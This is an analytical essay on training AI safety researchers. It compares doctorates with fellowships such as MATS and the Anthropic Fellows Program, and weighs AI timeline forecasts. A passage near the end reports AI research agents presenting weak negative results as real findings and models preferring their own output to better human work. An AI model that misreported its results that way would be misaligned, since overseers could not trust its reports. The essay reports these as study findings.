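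Applications seem somewhat better at predicting who will publish. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs between 0.72 and 0.78 across four cohorts, and reviewers' scores for applicants' earlier publications contributed the most in the two cohorts that had them. These figures overstate how well the model predicts, because MATS tested it on the same people it used to build it, and one cohort had only 21 people. People who have published before may also publish again because they need to finish a doctorate or get an academic job, whatever the quality of their research.

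### Can a test measure research taste?

Research taste is harder to test than programming. In 2026, many MATS mentors tried to test it by asking applicants to evaluate an imaginary research direction involving nanobots. MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* includes usable scores for 393 people.

| Grade | Applicants | Ranked by at least one mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
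| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Cheated using AI | 24 | 12% |

The test predicted who would be ranked about as well as the overall application score did for the same people (AUC 0.63 versus 0.62). The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so they seem to measure different things. Using both raised the AUC to 0.67, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

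However, mentors' choices are a poor check on the taste test. CodeSignal scores also predicted who got in, and mentors may have seen the taste scores before they chose. Nobody yet knows whether people with good taste scores did better research. The 24 people MATS caught cheating scored as highly on average as the best honest group, so any undetected cheaters would have seemed to have excellent taste.

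Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran one of the research streams that applicants could choose, and they set their own five-hour research engineering task, which provides a more independent check. Among the 87 people who completed it, the overall application score had a correlation of only 0.05 with the result (margin of error −0.17 to 0.26), according to MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation among all applicants was probably higher. The coding test had a slightly higher correlation, at 0.15, but that could also be due to chance.

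The application score's figures show how much selection can matter. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the score's AUC for predicting whether a mentor ranked an applicant was 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants for experimental research, but only 0.68 among the 791 who reached the mentors. Part of this drop is automatic, because mentors never saw most of the low scorers and so couldn't rank them.

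Some mentors wanted people who had been rejected because of their scores. Neel Nanda runs his own selection process and trains people before choosing among them. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that fourteen of his trainees had failed the central review, yet mentors ranked eight of them, mostly through Nanda's process. Nanda had much more evidence than a written application provides. Until those fellows have ratings or published work, there is no way to tell whether his judgment or the score was more accurate.

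Mentors also disagree about what they want, so a single test of research ability would have to suit different preferences. The correlation between the overall score and a mentor's ranking was typically about 0.20, but above 0.5 for some mentors and negative for others, according to MATS's *Part D — Convergent & exploratory analyses*. Interpretability mentors gave a lot of weight to mathematics, for example, while mentors working on ways to control and oversee AI favoured software engineering and soft skills.

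### How good are mentors' ratings?

Mentors rate each fellow on skill in the research area, execution, safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one overall impression accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these four ratings. Psychologists call this a halo effect. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments may also give them a high mark for safety knowledge without thinking much about it.

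Mentors' ratings correlate only weakly with the grades reviewers give the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. The correlation fell from 0.23 in the seventh cohort to 0.11 and then 0.06, according to MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*. The grades also had almost no relationship with later publications. The grades may measure something that mentors don't value, or one or both measures may be mostly noise.

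Noise in the ratings makes every predictor look weaker than it is. If half the variation in ratings were noise, a quality with a true correlation of 0.40 with performance would show a correlation of only 0.28. Some of the variation MATS couldn't explain is probably disagreement about who did well.

The ratings also bear on the argument between Ryan Kidd and Oliver Habryka about whether MATS fellows have been getting worse. MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings out of ten of 7.20, 7.34 and 7.16 for the sixth, seventh and eighth cohorts, then 7.52 for the ninth. These averages don't show the decline that Habryka described, and they don't show the rise that Kidd reported until the ninth cohort, though Kidd may have been looking at earlier cohorts too. Mentors may also expect more as applicants improve, which would keep the average flat. Kidd also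 cited rising CodeSignal scores, which now look like a poor sign of research quality.

### American physician-scientists

The same problem appears in much larger groups. American MD-PhD programmes train people as both doctors and researchers, and take about eight years. *Admissions to MD-PhD programs* (Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,659 graduates of 80 such programmes. It also examined 593 people who had graduated from or left the programmes at two universities, for whom it had publication records and the admissions committee's scores.

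University grades, medical admission test scores, time spent between degrees and several personal characteristics did not usefully predict who would finish within eight years, who would drop out, how much students would publish, or who would later spend at least half their time on research. Adding the admissions committee's overall scores, which reflected interviews as well as written applications, didn't improve predictions of dropping out or publications. Even the number and prominence of the papers students wrote during the PhD did not predict who would go on to work somewhere suited to research, though only 255 people had got far enough to be included.

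"Failed to predict" here means that the model could not reliably identify which individuals would end up in research workplaces. Those who did had slightly different average test scores from those who didn't, but the two groups' scores overlapped almost completely.

Everyone in the study had been admitted to a program, so range restriction applies here as well. It may matter less for grades, because the graduates' averages ran from 2.09 to the maximum of 4.00, but someone admitted with a 2.09 average must have had other strengths. The study also measures success by time spent on research, not by the quality of the work. A graduate who spends 60% of the week on routine experiments therefore counts as a success, while one who sees patients most of the week and makes an important discovery in one day of research a week does not. And since nearly everyone in the study completed a doctorate, it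 can't show whether having one makes people better researchers.

### What predicts performance in other jobs?

Personnel psychologists have compared selection methods across many occupations for decades. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares its revised estimates with those of an influential 1998 review. Both columns of estimates in the table are correlations with overall job performance. The last column converts the revised correlation into the chance that an applicant who scores in the top half also performs in the top half, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

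| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance of top-half performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% |

A structured interview, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer grades the answers on a fixed scale, predicts performance much better than an ordinary conversation does. Years of experience predict it barely better than chance.

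Most of the estimates fell because earlier reviewers had corrected too much for range restriction. About 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job. Employers had usually hired them by some other method, so the range of their scores on the new test was not especially narrow. The reviewers still applied large corrections taken from studies of applicants. Some psychologists think the new corrections are too small.

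The correlations also vary widely around these averages from one workplace to another. In about one setting in ten, the correlation is below 0.18 for structured interviews and below 0.21 for work samples. Employers can predict performance better by combining methods. Across combinations of five common predictors, Sackett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.47.

These figures come from ordinary jobs, and none of them is for holding a degree. Years of experience are a poor proxy for a doctorate, since someone can spend five years in a job without being taught research. Work samples suit people who already have the skills, so they may be less useful for choosing beginners who will learn after they start.

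Even so, they weaken the case for ignoring degrees. The earlier illustration, in which 30% of applicants with doctorates and 10% of those without would make good researchers, assumed a very accurate work sample. With a correlation of 0.33, a strong result might mean a score in the top fifth, which about 35% of good researchers and 16% of others would reach. The chances of being a good researcher then become:

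| | Strong sample | Weak sample |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 48% | 25% |
| No doctorate | 20% | 8% |

An applicant with a doctorate and a weak work sample is now slightly more likely to be good than one with a strong work sample and no doctorate, which reverses the earlier result. The 30% and 10% are invented, so the table doesn't show that doctorates are informative. A public record of several research projects is probably much better evidence than a typical work sample, but nobody seems to have measured how much better.

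### Results that change a field

MATS looked at ratings, research plans and publications. Brass and colleagues looked at whether people finished, published and stayed in research, and Sackett and colleagues looked at overall job performance. None of the three studies measured whether someone produced the rare result that changes a field, such as the Transformer.

Such results are too rare for studies of this size. Suppose that one fellow in 200 eventually produces one. The three cohorts in MATS's model of ratings had 179 fellows in total, so there is about a 40% chance that none of them will. MATS would need to follow about 4,000 fellows to find 20 who do, and would have to wait years to learn who they were.

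A mentor's rating after a few months wouldn't identify them either. In the ninth cohort, 40% of fellows averaged eight or more out of ten, which leaves little room to distinguish a very good researcher from an extraordinary one. A fellow whose ambitious project has produced nothing by the end of the programme may also get a lower rating than one whose modest project worked.

Predictors of good average performance could even be misleading about who will do the most important research. If those people are brilliant at one thing and poor at others, a score that adds up several abilities will tend to reject them. A programme could test this by reserving a few places for applicants whom one mentor rates very highly and the others don't want, then comparing their work with everyone else's ten years later.

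## How well short programmes train researchers

For many newcomers to AI research, the main alternative to a doctorate is a fellowship or residency. Google, MATS and Anthropic have each published results from such a programme.

### The Google Brain Residency

Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, launched a one-year residency in October 2015 for people who wanted to start a career in machine learning research. The first 27 residents arrived in June 2016. Some were new graduates with anything from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate, in subjects including physics, biology and neuroscience, and others had spent years in industry (Dean and Phillips, *Google Brain Residency Program*, 2017).

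Within seven months the residents had submitted 21 papers, though at least one piece of work went to both a workshop and a larger conference. *The Google Brain Residency Program* (Metz and Liu, 2017) reports that by the end of the year they had over 30 papers at leading venues and another 18 under review. One early paper, in which a neural network designs other neural networks, had only two authors, the resident Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google.

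So people new to the field can help produce publishable research within months if they work beside experts and can use Google's computers. But every paper on the seven-month list had at least one author who wasn't a resident, and the list doesn't show who thought of the ideas. Google also didn't break the papers down by the residents' degrees, so residents who already had doctorates may have written a large share of them.

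Many of the first residents stayed at Google Brain as full-time staff, while others began doctorates at universities such as Stanford, Berkeley and Oxford. Melody Guan, whose background was in statistics, physics and chemistry, said the residency was her first experience of deep learning and of serious programming. She had planned a doctorate in statistics but instead began a doctorate in computer science at Stanford. Residents who chose doctorates may have felt they had more to learn, or may have wanted the credential, which employers still usually required for research posts.

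*Highlights from the 3rd Cohort of the Google AI Residency Program* (Meckley, 2019) reports that the programme had grown to nearly 100 residents by 2019. Google then let residents extend their stay from 12 months to up to 18, partly to improve their results, which suggests that a year was too short for some.

### MATS

The main MATS programme lasts 12 weeks. Fellows who start in January 2027 will get $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel and, for technical research, up to $16,000 a month of computing power, according to MATS. About 75% of fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and these extensions account for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the programme (MATS, 2026).

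Mentors meet their fellows at least once a week. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Drew, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) found that the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them. At that rate, a fellow would get 24 hours of a mentor's time in 12 weeks, or 128 hours in total with a one-year extension. Gleave's minimum for a developing researcher is an hour every other week, which comes to 120 hours over a five-year doctorate with 48 working weeks a year. An hour every week would come to 240.

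The longest version of MATS may therefore provide as much mentoring as a doctorate with little supervision, in about a quarter of the time. But mentors may give less time during the extension, when MATS expects fellows to work with high autonomy. A doctoral student also has years to find out whether a slow project works, and extra meetings can't replace that time.

Few fellows are beginners. MATS's ideal technical applicant already has research experience, generally at postgraduate level. Of the 63 people in the winter 2023–24 programme, 28% had a doctorate or were studying for one, and 3% had no college education. In a MATS survey of people from its first four programmes, the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a doctorate for 20%.

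Those figures understate how academic the alumni were, because some were partway through a doctorate. One had gone back to Imperial College and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a PhD project. Another said that leaving for MATS had slightly harmed the relationship with their supervisor.

In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of the 72 respondents were doing alignment research, including 29% who were working independently. Two-thirds had published alignment research, though most commonly as LessWrong posts. MATS later said that about 80% of all its alumni work in AI safety or security. Its most recent figure is 75% of those who finished before 2026, and MATS doesn't explain the fall.

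*Where do AI safety fellows go*, an outside analysis by Chris Clay, found a similar rate. Clay reviewed the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. Clay judged by eye who counted as working in the field, and called the result "more directional than a conclusion". More than a fifth of the people had done at least one other fellowship, so several programmes may be counting the same people as successes.

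MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses. MATS lists the benefits that they named most often:

| Benefit | Times named |
|---|---|
| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

When MATS alumni named what had helped them, they mentioned skill and a stronger résumé almost equally often. A mentor's reference, like a résumé, works mainly by persuading employers. Résumés and references together received 51 mentions, though some people may have named both. If the alumni are right, MATS is at least as valuable for showing ability as for teaching it.

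### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic started its programme in March 2025 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. The pilot lasted six months and was meant mainly for mid-career technical professionals. Each fellow was supposed to finish as first or joint first author of a paper. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 people have taken part.

Anthropic tells applicants to its fellows programme that they don't need a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers. They must be fluent in Python, and they go through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic hasn't said how many fellows have doctorates.

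Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor. In one project, fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. In another, they gave one model a preference for owls and trained a second model on number sequences the first had generated, and the second model developed the same preference.

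When recruiting fellows for mid-2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. A later notice, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, attributes that figure to a single early cohort. The current figure is that over 65% of all fellows have published work from the fellowship. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, and a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that newer fellows are doing worse.

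Anthropic first said that over 40% of fellows had received a full-time offer, and now says that over 35% of those in past cohorts joined the company. The second figure may be lower only because some people turn down offers. For example, both statements would be true if 45% received an offer and 80% of those accepted, since 36% would then have joined.

Either way, these are impressive numbers for a programme with no formal entry requirements. An employer that hires someone after watching them do research for four months has much better evidence of their ability than an interview provides. It also has more reason to judge carefully than a survey respondent does, because it pays for a bad hire. The hiring figure doesn't show whether the fellows learned to do research during those four months or could nearly do it when they arrived.

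### What would the fellows have done otherwise?

Suppose a programme admits 100 people, and 75 of them are working in AI safety 18 months later. If 60 would have been doing so without the programme, it is responsible for 15 careers. If only 10 would have, it is responsible for 65. Either way, the programme would advertise a 75% success rate.

MATS's selection makes the first case quite plausible. It accepted 15% of applicants in winter 2023–24 and a much smaller share in later years, and it looks for skilled people who are strongly motivated to work on safety. In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to the field, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered safety research anyway.

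*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 programmes, including MATS and the Anthropic fellowship. None had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Those that discussed what participants would have done without the programme had only asked the participants themselves. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

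The response rate can matter a lot. MATS was one of the few programmes to publish it. In its 2024 survey, 46% of alumni responded, and 78% of those were doing alignment research. The share among all alumni could therefore have been anywhere from 36%, if none of the others were doing such research, to 90%, if all of them were. People with good news are probably more likely to answer, so the true share was more likely below 78% than above it. MATS said at the time that it was also looking up where each person worked, which would avoid this problem. Clay's figure also avoids it.

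Alumni also have trouble judging what would have happened without the programme. Most said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but those words cover a wide range of beliefs. One alumnus thought they would have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job.

Some individual accounts are more convincing because they explain what the programme changed. Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, the safety organisation he runs, almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. He explains in MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the future founders saw one another's work at MATS before committing to anything.

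Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers as fast as possible, even if many would have arrived eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said it had done so by one to six months. Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but had never published the results.

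Even a fellow who would never have entered the field without a fellowship may add little to it. If an employer has two equally good candidates and hires the one from MATS, the programme changes who gets the job but not how much research gets done. This matters more if the main shortage is of supervisors. A fellowship can still save an employer time finding and testing people. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect.

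### Comparing fellows with near misses

Thomas-Walters proposes following applicants who scored just above and just below a programme's cut-off, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Application scores are noisy, so the two groups should be about equally able and motivated. If those just above the cut-off later do much better, the programme is probably the reason. She suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admissions decision, with publications as a second measure. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the other data is on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings.

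Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff score works only if the score decides who gets in. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, studied people who applied for postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health between 1996 and 2008. Reviewers scored each application, but staff then weighed the scores against their institute's priorities, so the awards didn't follow the scores closely enough for this comparison. The researchers instead matched fellows with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and backgrounds. They found that a fellowship raised the chance of later winning a major independent research grant by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points.

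MATS would run into the same difficulty. In 2026 an applicant's overall score decided only whether they could apply to mentors, and MATS found that mentors ranked almost none of the applicants just above the cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it were therefore about equally unlikely to attend, so comparing them would not show the programme's effect.

It would be better to compare the lowest-ranked people on each mentor's list who received offers with the highest-ranked people on the same list who didn't. MATS put about 63 people on its waiting list that year. The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting effects of various sizes at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that half of the people near the cutoff would end up working in AI safety without the programme.

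| Share of fellows who end up in AI safety | People needed in each group | Cohorts needed, at 63 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 36 | 1 |
| 70% | 91 | 2 |
| 60% | 385 | 7 |

MATS could detect a large effect with records it already has. Detecting a ten-point effect would take more than two years at its new rate of three cohorts a year, and longer if some people on the waiting list later got places. Smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

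The study would still miss the effect on the strongest participants, because it measures only the effect on people who barely got in. One commenter who had selected people for ML4Good, another training programme, said that the best three participants in a group of 15 often seem to have more impact than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. If Hobbhahn is right about Apollo, Thomas-Walters is wrong in at least one important case, but neither side has general evidence.

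A lottery among the strongest applicants would measure a programme's effect on them. Kidd opposes this because he thinks that very powerful AI is probably only a few years away and that volunteer mentors would refuse to work with anyone but their first choices. A lottery only among applicants a mentor considers equally good would avoid most of the mentors' objection, but it wouldn't measure the effect on the few applicants a mentor clearly prefers, who may have the most impact.

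*Early-career setback and future career impact* found that scientists who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health later outperformed those who narrowly won one, despite receiving an average of $290,000 less from the agency over the next five years. A fellowship is different from a grant, but a programme can't safely assume that the people it admits will do better than those it turns away.

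None of these comparisons would show whether a fellowship can replace a doctorate. Rejected applicants go on to jobs, other fellowships and universities, so comparing fellows with them measures the fellowship against a mix of alternatives. A direct comparison would require following people who were offered both a fellowship and a doctoral place, and accounting for why they chose one over the other.

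### From contributor to research lead

The evidence is strongest for skill in carrying out research. Many Google residents and Anthropic fellows finished papers within a year, and both companies hired a good number of them. Some must have learned part of this skill during the programme, since people such as Guan had barely written code before.

There is less evidence on research taste. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS fellows rated their own improvement on ten-point scales, and Drew and colleagues report these averages:

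| Ability | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge | 1.93 |
| Depth of technical skill | 1.53 |
| Research taste | 1.35 |
| Explaining how research would reduce risk | 1.25 |

The gaps are small, and people may change their standards as they learn. In *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, two fellows rated their understanding of the main alignment agendas lower after the programme than before. They may have discovered how much they didn't know. Another explanation, from a former fellow, is that concentrating on a few areas can leave someone with a worse view of the whole field.

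The way projects start also limits how much research taste fellows can develop. Most MATS mentors helped to shape their fellows' topics, and some assigned them. Gleave's objection to engineering jobs applies here too, since a fellow who spends four months on a mentor's idea gets little practice at choosing between ideas. The MATS extension and a doctorate both give more room for that practice.

Several people have nevertheless gone from MATS to leading research. Joseph Bloom, who heads a team on model transparency at the UK's AI Security Institute, took part in winter 2023–24. MATS lists his degrees as computational biology and statistics and doesn't mention a doctorate. Nina Panickssery joined Anthropic after MATS and now mentors others. Hobbhahn had already done a doctorate in machine learning, and Johannes Treutlein started one after the programme before he joined Anthropic.

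Most of the alumni MATS chose to advertise its work had further research experience before they led anyone. Drew and colleagues call mentored research "a crucial input to the development of research leads", which is a much more modest claim than saying that 12 weeks can produce a research lead. About 10% of alumni have co-founded organisations, but a founder may let someone else choose the research questions. MATS could learn more by recording how many of its 631 alumni now set a research agenda for other people, how long that took them, and which of them have a doctorate.

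## How faster AI progress changes the value of long training

A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It may miss that date by years, but the student still has to guess whether the field will need human researchers in 2032, and what for. Choosing a fellowship of a few months involves much less guesswork because it ends so much sooner.

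### Is there time for a degree?

A model with two numbers shows the trade-off. Let p be the constant probability each year that a person's chance to contribute ends. It might end because AI systems do the research better, or because companies have already built the systems that the research could have made safer. Let q be the yearly value of the person's research after a degree, where the research they could do today is worth 1 a year.

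Suppose someone without a degree contributes one unit of work a year, a graduate contributes q units, and each year there is a probability p that the chance to contribute ends. Someone who starts work now can expect to contribute 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p units in total. Someone who takes a five-year degree first can expect to contribute q/p units after graduating if the chance to contribute lasts that long, which has probability (1 − p)^5. The degree therefore leads to a larger expected contribution if q(1 − p)^5 is greater than 1.

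A degree that triples the value of someone's research breaks even when p is about 20%, while one that raises that value by half breaks even at about 8%. The table shows how large q must be for training of different lengths to be worth the delay.

| Chance of ending each year | 12 weeks | One year | Three years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 8% | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.28 | 1.52 |
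| 20% | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 3.05 |
| 50% | 1.17 | 2.00 | 8.00 | 32.00 |

A short fellowship is easy to justify in every row. The length of a doctorate hardly matters at 2% but matters a lot at 20%, where a three-year British doctorate has to improve someone's research far less than a five-year American one to be worthwhile.

This version of the model undervalues doctorates because it gives no value to the student's own research. Suppose instead that the student produces a fraction w of what they would have produced in a job, and let s = (1 − p)^5. The degree is then the better choice if w(1 − s) + qs > 1. The next table gives the highest p at which a five-year degree still breaks even.

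| Value of research after the degree (q) | No useful research during it | Half as much as in a job | 80% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8% | 13% | 22% |
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 20% | 28% | 38% |

A student whose thesis is as useful as the job would have been loses nothing by delaying the job, so any improvement the degree brings makes it worthwhile. Two people on the same programme could therefore be right to make opposite choices if one has an adviser who lets her test the safety of current models and the other has to spend four years on a topic he considers irrelevant.

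People also learn on the job, which reduces the advantage of a degree. If someone who starts work now would be doing research worth 2 a year after five years, a degree with q = 3 and no useful research along the way breaks even at 13% instead of 20%. The relevant q is the improvement over what the person would have become without the degree. Nobody can measure that from the careers of people with doctorates, because those careers don't show how the same people would have done without one. Training is hard to separate from selection for the same reason.

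### What the forecasts imply

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its "AI 2027" scenario, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If either event ended people's chance to contribute, p would be around 50%, and a five-year degree would have to make someone's research 32 times as valuable, which nobody claims a doctorate does.

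A panel of AI experts gave much later dates in April and May 2026. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 2047. Together, the experts' 80% and their median date imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2% a year. At that rate, a five-year degree is worth doing if it improves someone's research by 11%.

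The forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. The panel's definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. AI could take over AI research long before it met that standard in law and accounting. Under Lifland and colleagues' definition, a superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Even then, people and AI together might do better than AI alone, so human researchers could still be useful.

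Recent experience favours the earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. There is a similar sign in the panel's own survey, where experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest software tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability would take a person 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

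But a forecast for 2027 can be wrong even if most past forecasts were too slow, and the AI Futures Project's views have changed quickly. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The large shift came in November, mainly because of a single METR report on one company.

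METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Their most aggressive August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. However, METR had no controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

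A student who enrols this year could see several more revisions of this size before graduating, so it makes little sense to plan around a single date. Allowing for this uncertainty also strengthens the case for long training. If the chance to contribute were certain to end in exactly ten years, a five-year degree would leave half the time, so q would have to exceed 2. If instead the chance had a constant risk of ending, with even odds of lasting ten years, q would have to exceed only 1.4. The threshold is lower because the possibility of a very long career helps the degree more than the risk of an early end hurts it.

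The same thing happens when people are unsure about p. Suppose someone has a 40-year career ahead, would do no useful research during a degree with q = 1.5, and thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 40%. The table shows the expected value of their research.

| | Start now | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress (p = 2%) | 27.7 | 34.4 |
| Fast progress (p = 40%) | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Average | 15.1 | 17.3 |

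Getting the degree is the better choice on average, although there is an even chance that the person loses nearly all the research they could have done. This assumes that a year of research is equally valuable whether progress is fast or slow. Many safety researchers would reject that assumption, because if progress is fast, a few people have to solve the problem in a few years. Starting now is better if a year of research is worth more than about three times as much under fast progress as under slow progress. Capabilities researchers have less reason to value the years so differently.

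Students can also leave early. Suppose the person in the example could tell after one year that progress was fast, and immediately left to start work. A year of research would then have to be worth nearly seven times as much under fast progress for starting now to be the better choice. The option to leave makes enrolling less risky than the length of the degree suggests, provided that employers still hire beginners when the student leaves.

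### What agents can do without help

A researcher with plenty of time can still train for the wrong work. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its agents finish research tasks that staff give them. The unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI points out that staff also changed what they delegated, so better choices of tasks could explain some of the rise.

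That effect could be large because success varies so much by task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). If those were the only two kinds of task, and staff raised the share of training-run checks from 20% to 40%, average success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

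The gap between the two tasks also complicates the common prediction that agents will replace engineers first and leave the thinking to people. Hard systems engineering is execution, since someone else has already decided what to build, but agents are still bad at it. A person who spends years learning to make models run efficiently may keep a scarce skill for longer than someone who mainly supervises experiments.

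Agents have more trouble with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, but not the papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, separate credit for chips, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

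The agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, so a lack of ideas wasn't their main problem. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of the model credit unspent.

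The agents lacked the judgement to see that the evidence didn't answer the question and that they should start again. This judgement is close to the experimental discipline that Gleave thinks a doctorate teaches.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. A second agent, built on an OpenAI model, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the questions. Newer models have since replaced both models tested.

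Some of the same faults remain in newer systems. Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it risky to let a model decide when its research is finished.

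AI scores are rising fast. In February, an Epoch researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. By October, the leading models scored 65% on a broader set of tasks that included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82%. Because the February tasks were different, only the last two scores are a reasonable guide to the pace, and two scores a month apart are too few to establish a trend.

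### Will human time or compute run out first?

As AI does more of the research, researchers in effect become supervisors, with more work to direct and check. By October, agents at OpenAI ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four at once at their daily peak. If checking a day's work by one agent took an hour (an invented figure), the average researcher would spend 5.7 hours a day on it. Checking eight agents would fill an eight-hour day, so a ninth would be useless because nobody would have time to look at its work. Researchers at OpenAI complained of "AI slop", so checking takes real effort.

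*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, held in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then gradually works more independently. In the early stage, it speeds up everyone's research, but human oversight limits the gain. In the last stage, it runs whole cycles of research. One professor expected companies to remove people "by all means" at that point because they would be the bottleneck.

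The limit on compute came up mainly when participants discussed whether companies would sell access to such systems or keep them in-house. In ten interviews, people said companies would have to choose between using their chips to run AI researchers and using them to serve customers. One former employee of a leading company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. At that rate, a company would want far more compute than it could buy. The main limit may therefore shift from human attention to compute once people stop checking the work.

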